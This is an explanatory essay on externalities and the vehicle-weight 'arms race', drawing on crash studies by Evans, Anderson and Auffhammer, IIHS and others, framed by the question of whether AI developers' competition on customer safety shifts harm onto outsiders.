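# When Market Incentives Make AI Safer for Buyers and Riskier for Everyone Else

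## How a product can protect its buyer and endanger others

When a family replaces a small car with a heavier one to be safer in a crash, the extra weight protects them but makes a collision worse for the people in the other vehicle. The family pays for the steel and the fuel, but nobody pays for the added risk to strangers. Many people buy large vehicles for the space, but safety is a real motive too. Scott (2022), in *Pounds That Save*, treated fatal accidents, in which chance largely determines who dies, as shocks that made the risk of driving more vivid to people who knew the victims, and found evidence that consumers choose larger vehicles as an investment in their own safety. Strong Towns' *The Stakes in the SUV “Arms Race” Go Way Beyond Safety* quotes a widely shared post by a man whose wife and child were in an SUV when they survived a head-on collision with a delivery truck, and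 who asked readers not to put their families in small cars.

AI developers also compete for customers who care about their own safety and do not want a product that leaks their files or loses their money. Does that competition make AI products safer for people who never bought them, more dangerous, or neither?

A customer is a person or firm that buys or uses a product and can stop doing so. An outsider is anyone affected by the product who neither bought it nor uses it. Customers' ability to leave gives the seller a reason to look after them. A driver whose car keeps failing can buy another make next time, but a cyclist hit by that car has no purchase to withhold. The same person can be a customer of one product and an outsider to another, so the family in the heavy car is an outsider to every other car on the road.

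An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Pollution is the usual example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluting firm produces too much because it weighs only its own costs, which are lower than the costs to society as a whole. Externalities can also benefit outsiders. A company does too little research because other firms use the resulting knowledge and the company earns only part of the gain. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others and subsidise people whose activities benefit others. A Pigouvian tax equals the extra harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

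### A worked example

In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) describe a car buyer who adds weight until one more pound brings no more benefit than it costs in materials and fuel. The buyer doesn't consider the danger to other road users, and so chooses a heavier car than would be best for everyone. A tax equal to the external cost of the extra weight would reduce the car's weight to the efficient level.

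An invented example illustrates how large the gap can be. A buyer chooses an amount of protection, x, and all benefits, costs and harms are measured in money. Protection benefits the buyer by 10x − x²/2, so each further unit is worth a little less than the one before. It costs the buyer 2x and does 3x of harm to other people.

At any level x, additional protection is worth 10 − x per unit to the buyer and costs the buyer 2. The buyer therefore adds protection until 10 − x = 2, at x = 8. Someone who also counted the harm to others would treat each unit as costing 5 and stop when 10 − x = 5, at x = 5. A tax of 3 per unit raises the buyer's own cost from 2 to 5, so the buyer chooses x = 5 without having to know or care about the harm to others.

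Without the tax, the buyer's net gain at x = 8 is 32 and the harm to others is 24, which leaves a total of 8. At x = 5, the buyer's net gain is 27.5, the harm is 15, and the total is 12.5. Leaving the market alone therefore reduces the total by 4.5.

Moving from 5 to 8 gives the buyer 10.5 of extra protection and does 9 of extra harm to others, so everyone together is better protected by only 1.5. The buyer spends 6 to get it, which leaves a net loss of 4.5. Anderson and Auffhammer suggest that, with real cars too, the contest for weight may change total deaths little, and its main cost may be the money spent on vehicles that are more expensive to build and run. They compare it to a stadium in which everyone stands up and nobody sees any better than when all were sitting.

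In this example, the efficient level of harm is above zero, at 15, because the first five units protect the buyer by more than they cost everybody. A ban on the product would reduce the total net gain to 0, which is worse than the untaxed market's 8. The tax reduces the buyer's net gain from 32 to 12.5, and 15 of the 19.5 lost goes to the government as revenue. Whether outsiders receive any of that money is a separate decision.

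The constant harm of 3 per unit is a simplification. Anderson and Auffhammer found that external costs rise roughly in a straight line with vehicle weight. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body founded by insurers, reports newer figures that show a quite different pattern. Adding 500 pounds to a lighter-than-average car mostly protects its driver, while adding the same weight to an already heavy pickup does almost nothing for its driver and endangers people in other cars. When harm varies like this, the correct tax on a unit depends on who adds it.

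If each unit of protection instead helps other people by 3, the buyer still stops at 8, because the buyer's own benefit and cost have not changed. The efficient level is x = 11, where 10 − x + 3 = 2, so the market supplies too little. A subsidy of 3 per unit would close this gap, as the tax did in the earlier case.

| Protection x | Buyer's net gain | Total if each unit harms others by 3 | Total if each unit helps others by 3 |
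|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 8 (the buyer's choice) | 32 | 8 | 56 |
| 11 | 27.5 | −5.5 | 60.5 |

### Harm shifting, shared protection and neglected harm

Harm shifting occurs when a feature that lowers the customer's risk also raises an outsider's, as a car's weight does. Shared protection occurs when a feature lowers the risk to both. Better brakes, for example, spare the driver a crash and the pedestrian an injury. Shogren and Crocker (1991), in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, derived the corresponding results for environmental hazards. People who act separately buy too much protection when it passes the hazard on to someone else, and too little when it filters or dilutes the hazard. The overbuying gets worse when a more powerful party can move first.

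Much harm to outsiders fits neither description. Suppose a product does damage of 20 to other people whatever level of protection its buyer chooses, and a part costing 5 would prevent the damage. The part does nothing for the buyer, who declines to pay for it, and society is worse off by 15. This is neglected harm, which continues because nobody in the transaction pays for it. It need not be linked to the buyer's protection. Here x = 8 is the efficient level of protection, and a tax on x would make the buyer less safe without helping anyone else. A tax on the damage would work, because the buyer would rather spend 5 on the part than pay 20 in tax.

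The same vehicle can both shift harm and neglect it. An SUV's weight shifts harm. But for many years SUVs and pickups also had force-absorbing structures that did not line up with those of ordinary cars, so in a collision the larger vehicle missed the car's crumple zone and rode up over its hood. This mismatch had no obvious safety benefit for the SUV's own occupants, so it is closer to neglected harm. IIHS reports that automakers began to correct it in 2009 under a voluntary commitment the institute helped broker. This kind of fix does not require anyone to give up protection, but making a heavy vehicle lighter may well require that, at least where the weight was protecting someone.

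The distinction matters most when customers care more about their own safety or sellers compete harder to provide it. Suppose the buyer's benefit rises to 12x − x²/2, so that the buyer chooses 10 units instead of 8. The damage to outsiders then rises from 24 to 30 under harm shifting and stays at 20 under neglected harm, while under shared protection their benefit rises from 24 to 30. Evidence that AI products harm outsiders is therefore not enough to show that competition over customer safety is to blame. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists many AI harms that fall on third parties, including cyberattacks that AI models make cheaper and false content that other people must spend time checking. A developer that does nothing about these harms may simply be saving money. To call them harm shifting, one would have to show that a specific feature protects the customer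 and also makes matters worse for somebody else.

### Losses that come through prices

A Pigouvian tax should correct only some of the losses that outsiders bear. Economists since Jacob Viner have distinguished technical externalities, such as smoke or crash injuries, from pecuniary ones, which reach people through prices. *A Tale of Two Externalities* points out that an effect on third parties is necessary for market failure but not sufficient.

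Suppose many families decide they want heavy cars, and the price of a heavy car rises by $500. The next buyer loses $500 without having agreed to it, and the seller gains $500. Because money has only changed hands and no steel, time or health has been lost, total welfare need not fall. It can fall in some conditions, such as when a seller has the power to keep prices high. A price change can also ruin the person who loses from it, but that is a concern about how gains and losses are distributed, and it calls for different remedies than a technical externality does.

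With AI, it is not always easy to separate pecuniary effects from real costs. Faivre and Cen count higher electricity and water bills near data centres among the technology's main externalities. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. To the extent that this demand has raised the price of power, the effect is pecuniary, because households pay more and the sellers of electricity receive more. But utilities also build capacity for demand that data centres may never use, and regulators can let them recover the cost from other customers. Those households then pay for equipment that someone else required, a real cost that the data centre's own bill left out. Ohio's regulator has responded with a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity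 for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

Employment raises the same difficulty. Faivre and Cen write that replacing workers with AI is not in itself an externality, but that its wider effects can be, such as lower payroll-tax revenue and more people in need of public support. An employer saves part of a worker's lost wage and may pass some of that saving on to consumers as lower prices, whereas an injury in a road accident brings no such matching gain.

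### Why the parties do not settle it themselves

If extra protection harms outsiders more than it benefits the buyer, the outsiders could in principle pay the buyer to go without it. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) develops this idea. Coase objected to asking only how to restrain the party that does the harm, because restraint harms that party too. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and the third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is legally liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping that steer. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that payment by keeping it. The steer costs the rancher $3 in either case, so the herd ends up the same size.

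The worked example gives the same result. Increasing protection from x = 5 to x = 8 is worth 4.5 to the buyer after its cost and causes 9 of harm. A single outsider who knew this could offer the buyer any sum between 4.5 and 9 to stop at 5, and both would gain. If the law instead let the outsider forbid the harm, the buyer would pay for permission to have the first five units, but further units would not be worth the price. The law would determine who pays whom, and the level of protection would be 5 under either rule.

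Helbling gives the conditions for such a bargain: clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or one-sided information. Traffic fails nearly all of them. The buyer of a heavy car would have to negotiate with the people it will one day hit, whom no one can identify in advance. Every other driver bears too little of the risk to make negotiating worthwhile, and each has a reason to let the others pay. Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. He thought government regulation often did more harm than its supporters admitted, but was particularly likely to improve matters when many people are involved, as with factory smoke.

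## What heavier vehicles do for their occupants and to everyone else

Drivers cannot bargain with the strangers they might hit, so the danger a heavy vehicle poses to others on the road has no market price, and researchers have to estimate it from crash records. Heavy vehicles also tend to be longer, taller and stiffer than light ones, and to have different kinds of drivers. All these differences affect who dies in a crash, and some of them protect people outside the vehicle.

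### Weight, size and shape

Suppose two vehicles meet head-on, each travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, and stay locked together afterwards. If they weigh the same, both stop, and each one's velocity changes by 40 kilometres an hour. If one weighs 2,100 kilograms and the other 1,400, the wreck moves at 8 kilometres an hour in the direction the heavier vehicle was going. The heavier vehicle's velocity has changed by 32 and the lighter one's by 48. The two changes always add up to 80, so weight affects only how that total is split between the vehicles.

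The danger rises steeply with the difference in weight. *Causal influence of car mass and size on driver fatality risk* (Evans, 2001) reports that in head-on crashes between two cars, the ratio of the drivers' risks of death is roughly the ratio of the cars' masses raised to the power 3.58. When one car is 50% heavier than the other, as in the example above, the driver of the lighter car is about 4.3 times as likely to die as the other driver.

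Heavier cars are usually larger too, so this ratio mixes the effects of weight and size. Evans separated them with a formula for the risk r₁ to the driver of car 1 in a collision with car 2:

r₁ = k/(m₁ + m₂) × (m₂/m₁)^1.79

Here m₁ and m₂ are the cars' masses and k is a constant that sets the scale. The factor on the right is the effect of mass, which rises for one driver whenever it falls for the other. The factor on the left uses the masses as a stand-in for the cars' sizes and is the same for both drivers. A longer car has more metal to crumple, which gives everyone in the crash more time to slow down. Evans compares this effect to placing a very stiff mattress between the cars just before they hit.

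To separate the effect of weight from that of size, Evans asked whether a driver would be safer with bricks in the trunk. Crash records don't list bricks, so Evans used passengers as the added weight, collecting 3,118 head-on crashes in which one car held a driver and a front passenger and the other held only a driver. When the cars had equal mass, the accompanied driver's risk of dying was 14.5% lower than the lone driver's. Using the formula to separate the effects on the two drivers, Evans estimated that the passenger made the accompanied driver 7.5% less likely to die and the lone driver 8.1% more likely, raising total risk by 0.3%.

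Nobody in that sample was wearing a seat belt, and the split in risk between the two drivers depends on the formula. But if the formula is roughly right, adding weight to one of two equally heavy cars does little except move risk from its driver to the other driver, which is harm shifting. Extra crumpling length protects both drivers. When the lighter of two clearly unequal cars carries an extra passenger, total risk falls because the cars become closer in weight.

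Buyers can't easily see any of this in safety ratings. In the usual frontal test, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drives a vehicle into a fixed barrier at 40 miles an hour, so the energy of the crash depends on the vehicle's own weight. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* explains that the resulting ratings are useful only for comparing vehicles of similar size. In 2019 the institute crashed a small Kia into a midsize Kia SUV and a Toyota minicar into a large Toyota car. Monfort's *Vehicle size and weight* reports that both smaller models performed poorly against the larger ones, despite their good ratings.

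The mismatched heights of cars and older SUVs are one danger in a crash, and stiffness is another. If one vehicle has a stiff frame, the other crumples more.

### Light trucks in place of cars

American statistics group SUVs, pickups and vans together as light trucks. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, White (2004) used American crash data from 1995 to 2001 to measure how these vehicles affect the safety of their occupants and of other people. For every million light trucks that replaced cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year. For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people.

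An earlier version, White's 2002 working paper, gave a lower ratio. In it, replacing cars with light trucks led to 3,700 additional crashes a year that killed people outside the truck, and prevented 1,400 that would have killed people inside it. That is a little over 2.6 to 1, which White rounded to 2.5. The published figure of 4.3 supersedes it. Because the ratio changed so much between versions, it is better evidence that the added deaths outnumber the avoided ones than of by exactly how much.

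A comparison between trucks and cars also reflects every difference between them, including who drives them. Tyndall (2024) reports in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* that in American crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian, men were driving 89% of the pickups but 69% of vehicles overall. If pickup drivers also drive more aggressively, some of the deaths in such a comparison would have happened whatever they drove.

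### The effect of 1,000 pounds

Anderson and Auffhammer tried to isolate the effect of vehicle weight. In the version of their study published in 2014, they estimate that a collision with a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%. Their 2011 working paper details the method and gives a preferred estimate of 47%.

Anderson and Auffhammer used police reports from Florida, Kansas, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, Ohio, Washington and Wyoming, for various years between 1989 and 2005. These states recorded most vehicles' identification numbers, which the two used to look up each vehicle's weight without passengers or cargo. Their data covered 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, 2.8 million of them with complete information. Each vehicle counts once as the "striking" vehicle and once as the "struck" one, whoever was at fault. They estimated how the chance of a death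 in the struck vehicle varied with the weight of both vehicles, holding constant factors such as rain, darkness, the city, seat-belt use, and the drivers' age and sex.

An additional 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 0.11 percentage points, from an average of about 0.23%. Additional weight in the struck vehicle protected its occupants, but Anderson and Auffhammer's first estimate of that benefit was only about half as large as the harm. The estimate was too low because older people, who are more likely to die in a given crash, tend to drive heavier vehicles. After accounting for drivers' characteristics, they found that an additional 1,000 pounds reduced the risk to a vehicle's own occupants by 0.10 percentage points. Within a two-vehicle crash, the benefit and the harm of weight are therefore almost equal, much as Evans had found with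 passengers.

White's 4.3 to 1 is not directly comparable with this result, because White compared trucks with cars without isolating the effect of weight, and counted pedestrians and motorcyclists, who have no vehicle weight to protect them. Anderson and Auffhammer found that when the striking vehicle was a light truck, the chance of a death in the other vehicle rose by 0.09 percentage points, about 40% of the average, in addition to the effect of the truck's weight. They suggest that stiff frames or mismatched heights may be the cause. They also found that truck frames gave their own occupants little or no safety benefit.

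About a third of the vehicles in the sample had no recorded weight, and the police may hear of only half of all accidents. The missing weights seem to matter little, since the estimates were 46–51% in the four states with the fewest missing weights and 44% in the other four. A smaller national sample of crashes gave an estimate of 40%.

### Could the drivers be responsible?

Because Anderson and Auffhammer looked only at collisions, differences in how often drivers crash would not distort their estimate. It would still be distorted if drivers who crash more violently tend to choose heavy vehicles, and the researchers tried to rule this out in three ways.

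The first test used crashes between vehicles whose weights differed by no more than 200 pounds. If heavy vehicles attract reckless drivers, a crash between two of them should be especially deadly because it involves two such drivers. If driver behaviour explained the whole 47% increase, adding 1,000 pounds to both vehicles might have raised the death rate by 94%. Instead, the rate was 2% lower, a statistically insignificant difference. In single-vehicle crashes, where reckless drivers should also do worse, an extra 1,000 pounds was associated with a rise of just 3% in the death rate.

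This would be misleading if heavy vehicles were much safer in such crashes, because the extra safety could offset the effect of worse driving. Anderson and Auffhammer checked this against government barrier tests, in which heavier vehicles did no better than light ones. Evans, however, drew on several older sets of data in which the risk in crashes between cars of equal weight was inversely proportional to that weight, because heavier cars were also larger. By that relationship, raising both vehicles from the sample's average weight of 3,076 pounds to 4,076 should cut deaths by about 25%. If deaths actually fell by only 2%, the drivers of the heavier vehicles could each have been making crashes about 14% deadlier. Even on this unfavourable assumption, removing that from the 47% would leave an effect of nearly 30%.

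Another check compared vehicles of the same make and model before and after a redesign changed their weight. The Honda Civic, for example, gained 457 pounds between 1989 and 2005. If roughly the same kind of person buys a Civic in both years, a change in the harm it does is unlikely to come from its drivers. In the four states with detailed model data, the estimate was 47% without controlling for make and model and 58% with that control. But a redesign can also change a vehicle's length, height or stiffness, so the comparison controls for differences between drivers better than for other differences between vehicles.

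Finally, Anderson and Auffhammer used the number of people in the striking vehicle as an instrument, meaning something that changes the vehicle's weight but should not otherwise affect whether people in the other vehicle die. They counted each occupant as 164 pounds and controlled for the weight of the empty vehicle. Scaled up to 1,000 pounds, the effect was 46%, compared with 48% from the ordinary method on the same crashes. The instrument may be imperfect because people may drive differently with passengers, and Anderson and Auffhammer do not treat this estimate as more trustworthy than their main one. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8% to 84%. But it is close to Evans's result of 8.1% for a passenger of about 165 pounds, which comes to 49% per 1,000 pounds if the effect grows in proportion to weight.

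Each check could fail for a different reason, so separate errors would be unlikely to produce such similar answers. The checks are good evidence that a large part of the weight effect is real, but they don't cover the additional 0.09 points from light trucks. Anderson and Auffhammer accept that aggressive truck drivers may explain some of that figure, and leave it out of their estimate of the total cost.

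That total is $136 billion a year in the published version, which Anderson and Auffhammer say exceeds the estimated social cost of America's carbon emissions. The working paper's estimate was $151 billion. The calculation there started with a driver who chooses a 3,616-pound vehicle, the average for 2005 models, over the lightest car then in mass production, at 1,850 pounds. That choice causes about 0.00007 additional deaths a year in other vehicles, or seven for every 100,000 drivers. At the government's value of $5.8 million per life, this comes to $411 per driver. Adding up all drivers and including three-vehicle crashes gives $101.6 billion.

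The remaining $49.4 billion, about a third of the total, is the cost of pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths. Anderson and Auffhammer included all of these deaths regardless of vehicle weight, so this part is more a cost of driving than of weight. The total is also not a net loss from heavy vehicles, because it does not subtract the lives that weight saves inside them. However, they assumed that weight does not make collisions more frequent. Heavy vehicles take longer to stop, and earlier studies found light trucks 13–45% more likely to be in multi-vehicle collisions, though their drivers may account for some of that.

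### Where extra weight stops protecting

Among newer vehicles, the benefit of extra weight to occupants and the harm to others are less evenly matched. IIHS examined crashes between two vehicles that were each one to four years old, and calculated driver deaths per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year is one vehicle year). The average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds. The table shows the effect of adding 500 pounds to vehicles below and above that average, in crashes with cars.

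| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of the cars it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | up to 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | up to 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | up to 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | up to 1 fewer | 7 more |

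The institute's statistician Sam Monfort points out that a heavier-than-average vehicle mostly collides with lighter ones, so it already has the advantage in most crashes. More weight adds little to that advantage and makes crashes more dangerous for the other driver. A light car that gains weight, by contrast, is catching up with the vehicles around it. IIHS also credits better airbags and other protective equipment with reducing the relative benefit of being in a large vehicle. Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the study behind these figures, concludes that the benefit of weight levels off at about 4,000 pounds.

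Anderson and Auffhammer found the straight-line relationship between weight and harm in data on crashes up to 2005. It describes the risk once a collision has occurred, while deaths per registered vehicle also depend on how far, where and how people drive, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Those driving differences may also explain why heavy cars in the table look slightly worse for their own drivers, which we would not expect from the physics of a collision.

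Link's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans' lives in danger* describes a 2024 analysis by *The Economist* that found an even higher ratio of lives lost to lives saved among the heaviest vehicles. For every life that the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks saved, more than a dozen people died in other vehicles. If the heaviest tenth of vehicles were in a lighter class, deaths in multi-car crashes would fall by 12%.

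These findings limit when extra weight counts as harm shifting. When more weight in an already heavy pickup protects almost nobody, the danger it brings to others is closer to neglected harm. Buyers may still pay for the weight because they think it makes them safer. The institute's president, David Harkey, said American drivers commonly assume that if bigger is safer, even bigger must be safer. A manufacturer can sell weight to people who believe this whether or not it is true.

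### What redesigned front ends changed

In 2003, manufacturers voluntarily committed to lining up the front ends of SUVs and pickups with those of cars. *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012), an assessment for the federal road-safety regulator, describes the terms. A car's bumper zone lies between 16 and 20 inches from the ground. A light truck's main energy-absorbing structure had to overlap at least half of that zone, with at least half of the structure itself inside it. Otherwise, the truck needed a second structure, sometimes called a blocker beam, that reached down at least to the bottom of the zone. The deadline was September 2009, though some models complied years earlier.

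In 2011–16, according to IIHS, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in crashes with SUVs of more than 5,000 pounds than in crashes with other cars. By 2017–22, they were 20% more likely. Pickups went from 2.5 times as deadly as cars to 1.9 times. The institute attributes the improvement largely to the new front ends, together with stronger cars and side airbags.

The redesign probably explains only part of the fall from 90% to 20%. Much of the earlier sample already had the new front ends, because vehicles one to four years old in 2014 came from model years that complied with the agreement. Greenwell isolated the change better by comparing each truck's last three model years before compliance with its first three after, using crashes from the same calendar years. Deaths in the cars they hit were 17% lower for compliant SUVs and 5% higher for compliant pickups, though the difference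 for pickups could easily be chance. The number of models that improved was not significantly more than half. Greenwell concluded that there was some evidence of a benefit but not enough to be sure. If the 17% figure is right, that reduction alone would have lowered an excess risk of 90% to about 58%.

Over a longer period, the excess risk from SUVs of all weights fell even further. IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019) reports that it was 132% in 1989–92, 59% in 2009–12 and 28% in 2013–16. Monfort found that it had disappeared by 2017–22. The excess risk from pickups, however, was just under 160% in both 1989–92 and 2013–16, according to *Trends in aggressivity and driver risk for cars, SUVs, and pickups*.

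To find out whether the remaining difference came from weight or design, the IIHS researchers repeated their 2013–16 analysis using only vehicles weighing 3,500 to 4,000 pounds. Among these, pickups were 23% deadlier to car drivers than cars were, and SUVs were slightly less deadly. Most of the remaining difference between pickups and cars therefore seems to come from weight. In the older crashes that Anderson and Auffhammer studied, however, light trucks were considerably deadlier than cars of the same weight.

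The redesign did not reduce protection for SUV owners, and removing some of the weight might not either. IIHS found that by 2013–16, drivers of lighter pickups and SUVs no longer had much higher death rates than drivers of full-sized ones, and suggested that switching from steel to aluminium in the heaviest models could make them less dangerous to others without endangering their own occupants. But Monfort cites 2012 government research estimating that taking 100 pounds off every vehicle would increase deaths in crashes involving cars under 3,106 pounds by 1.6%, while taking weight off only the heaviest vehicles would not increase deaths.

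### People on foot

Pedestrians have no crumple zone to line up with a truck's, and they can't respond to heavier traffic by buying a heavier vehicle. The number of pedestrians killed each year in the United States rose from 4,300 in 2010 to 7,400 in 2021.

A vehicle's weight matters little to pedestrians, because any car is already so much heavier than a person that adding weight hardly changes the impact. Tyndall illustrates this with two perfectly elastic objects. If a 2,000-kilogram object hits a stationary 70-kilogram one at 45 miles an hour, the smaller object flies off at 87 miles an hour. Raising the larger object's weight to 3,000 kilograms increases that to only 88. The height of the front end matters more. A low hood hits the legs and tends to roll the person onto it, while a high one hits the chest or head and is more likely to push the person under the vehicle.

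To test this, Tyndall matched American crash records from 2016–21 to a Canadian database of vehicle dimensions and analysed 3,375 crashes involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. After accounting for speed, light, the pedestrian's age and other circumstances, he found that an extra 10 centimetres of front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk of the pedestrian dying. Weight also predicted deaths when he tested it alone, but only height remained statistically significant when he included weight, height and vehicle type together.

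Shorter people appear to be at greater risk. Another 10 centimetres of front-end height raised the risk of death by 19% for men, 31% for women and 81% for children, although the figure for children comes from only 411 crashes. The speeds were police officers' estimates, and Tyndall discarded about three-quarters of the original 13,783 crashes because some information was missing. Officers seem to have filled in reports more carefully when someone had died, since 9.1% of the pedestrians in the remaining crashes were killed, compared with 6.7% in the full set. He also had no measure of how steeply each hood sloped. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) measured front ends from photographs and used 17,897 crashes in seven states. Monfort cites the study as evidence that SUVs and pickups are more dangerous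 to pedestrians than cars are.

The estimated number of deaths depends on which vehicles are assumed to be replaced by cars. Tyndall (2021), in *Pedestrian deaths and large vehicles*, estimated that 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2018 if cars had been added instead of SUVs. His later estimate is much larger because it replaces every light truck, including those already common in 2000. It finds that between 749 and 1,179 of the pedestrians who died in 2021 would have lived, or 10–16% of that year's total. The range reflects uncertainty about whether drivers of light trucks, which hit pedestrians at slightly lower speeds than cars do, would go faster if they switched to cars.

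Limiting only the height of front ends would still let people buy light trucks. Tyndall calculates that a 1.25-metre limit would prevent between 293 and 509 pedestrian deaths a year. It would require changes to the most popular pickups, such as the Ford F-150, which averages 1.39 metres in his data. But about a third of the SUV models in the data, and a fifth of the pickups, are already below the limit. The Honda CR-V, a popular compact SUV, has never exceeded 1.24 metres.

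Height gives the buyer one safety advantage, a better view of the road ahead, but Anderson and Auffhammer note that a tall vehicle also blocks the view of the drivers behind it.

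## Whether self-protection sets off an arms race

A driver who can't see past a tall SUV can buy one too, which will then block the view of the driver behind. In an arms race like this, each buyer's self-protection makes others buy more of it. Harm to other people starts an arms race only if it also makes protection more valuable to them.

### Harm with and without feedback

When everyone in a stadium is seated, standing up improves a spectator's view only slightly. Once the row in front stands, it blocks the view of anyone still seated behind it, and standing becomes well worth the effort. A spectator who blows a horn also bothers the people nearby, perhaps more than one who stands, but the noise gives them no reason to buy horns.

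In the worked example of a buyer choosing protection, the harm is like the noise of the horn. Let x be the buyer's protection and y the amount that everyone else chooses. After paying for protection, the buyer gains 8x − x²/2 and loses 3y to other people's protection. That loss is the same whatever the buyer does, so the buyer chooses x = 8 whether the others choose 0 or 100. Everyone therefore chooses 8, although they would all be better off if everyone chose 5. A tax of 3 per unit of protection would still help by lowering everyone's choice to 5, even though there is no arms race in this example.

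Suppose each unit of protection also shields the buyer from some of the harm that others do, and that this shielding is worth 0.07 for every unit of protection the others have. If the buyer has x units and the others have y, the buyer's total becomes 8x − x²/2 − 3y + 0.07xy, which is largest at x = 8 + 0.07y. When the others add one unit, the buyer adds 0.07. If everyone behaves this way, protection settles at 8/(1 − 0.07), or about 8.6.

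More generally, if each buyer adds b units of protection when everyone else adds one, an initial increase grows by a factor of 1/(1 − b). If b is 0.5, the increase doubles, and if b is 1 or more, the race has no natural end. A strict arms race requires b to be above zero, so each buyer must gain more from another unit when others have more. A prisoner's dilemma requires only that each person does better by buying protection whatever the others do, and that everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had bought it.

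With or without feedback, the main loss may be money rather than lives, as Anderson and Auffhammer suggested. A Ford F-150 pickup costs 50–100% more than a Honda Accord or Toyota Camry, according to the Pedestrian Observations blog post *Large Cars are a Positional Good* (2025). Some of that difference pays for a bigger cabin and a load bed, which buyers may want for their own sake. Only the part they pay to have a heavier vehicle than other people is wasted when everyone does the same.

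### What studies of vehicle buyers have measured

The physics of collisions allows for feedback, because extra weight protects a driver more when other vehicles are heavy. By Evans's formula for head-on crashes, adding 100 kilograms to a 1,400-kilogram car removes about 60% more risk for its driver when the oncoming car weighs 2,100 kilograms than when it weighs 1,400.

That benefit levels off at about 4,000 pounds, which might slow the arms race. Streetsblog's *Study* (2025) points out that the average American car already weighs 4,100 pounds, and concludes that the arms race could end if people wanted it to. But if extra weight stops helping because a heavy vehicle mostly collides with lighter ones, as Monfort suggests, the threshold would rise as other vehicles got heavier.

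Li (2012), in *Traffic safety and vehicle choice*, used vehicle sales to try to measure the arms race among buyers. Over 25 years, light trucks had grown from 17% to about 50% of the new vehicles Americans bought. According to Li's summary in the magazine *Resources*, the study took estimates of how safe cars and light trucks are from crash analyses and built them into a model of vehicle demand, using sales from 1999 to 2006. The amount people pay for safer vehicles shows how much they value a lower risk of death, and this can be used to price the risk they impose on others. Over its lifetime, a light truck imposes $2,444 more in costs from deaths and serious injuries on other people than a car does.

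Li then simulated a tax of $2,444 on every new light truck sold in 2006. In the simulation, light truck sales fell by 12.3% and car sales rose by 8.8%. The tax prevented 204 "equivalent fatalities", a measure that counts 20 incapacitating injuries as one death, or 0.5% of the national total. Li attributes these sales and deaths to the arms race. By the same reasoning, the arms race accounts for about 14% of light trucks' market share between 1999 and 2006.

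A tax would reduce sales, however, even if no buyer cared what other people drove. In the worked example, the tax cuts protection from 8 to 5 with no feedback. Li's 12% is the share of trucks that people would not have bought if they'd had to pay for the danger to others. To measure the feedback, we would need to know how many trucks people buy because others have them.

In Scott's study, households bought larger vehicles after a neighbour died in a crash than after a neighbour survived one. This is more direct evidence of buyers' motives, but it doesn't show that heavier vehicles on the road cause the same fear.

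In *The Strategic Significance of Negative Externalities*, Nagler (2012) used 4,552 new-vehicle purchases by American households between 1997 and 2003 to test directly whether people were more likely to choose a light truck in states and years where light trucks made driving more dangerous. A 1% rise in the danger typically came with a 0.3–1% rise in light-truck sales, depending on the statistical model. In one set of models, the effect disappeared where demand for light trucks was unusually low. This is consistent with Nagler's theory, in which carmakers can respond to the growing disadvantage of cars by cutting their price. Where few people want trucks, the lower price may win back more car buyers than the danger drives away.

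These estimates may be biased because Nagler calculated the danger from light trucks' share of the vehicles in each state. Where people like trucks, they will own many and also buy many, whether or not they fear each other's. Nagler controlled for farmland, snow, unpaved roads and other influences, but acknowledges that some bias may remain. The size of the results also suggests bias. In Nagler's data, the yearly chance that a vehicle is involved in a fatal crash, as calculated from the light-truck share, rises from 0.009% where that share is lowest (19%) to 0.047% where it is highest (61%). If each additional percentage point of light trucks on the road adds to the danger at that rate, the estimates imply that it would lead another 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points of buyers to choose one. At any figure above 1, each increase would lead to a larger one until nobody bought a car.

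Nagler's theory matters even if the numbers are too high. He calls products like SUVs "combatant goods" because they do more harm to others than the alternatives do and protect their users better against that same harm. A company selling one may profit from making it more dangerous to others, since the danger pushes users of rival products to switch. A company that also sells cars has less reason to do this than one that sells only trucks, because some of the buyers it frightens would be switching from its own cars.

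### Ratings that leave out weight

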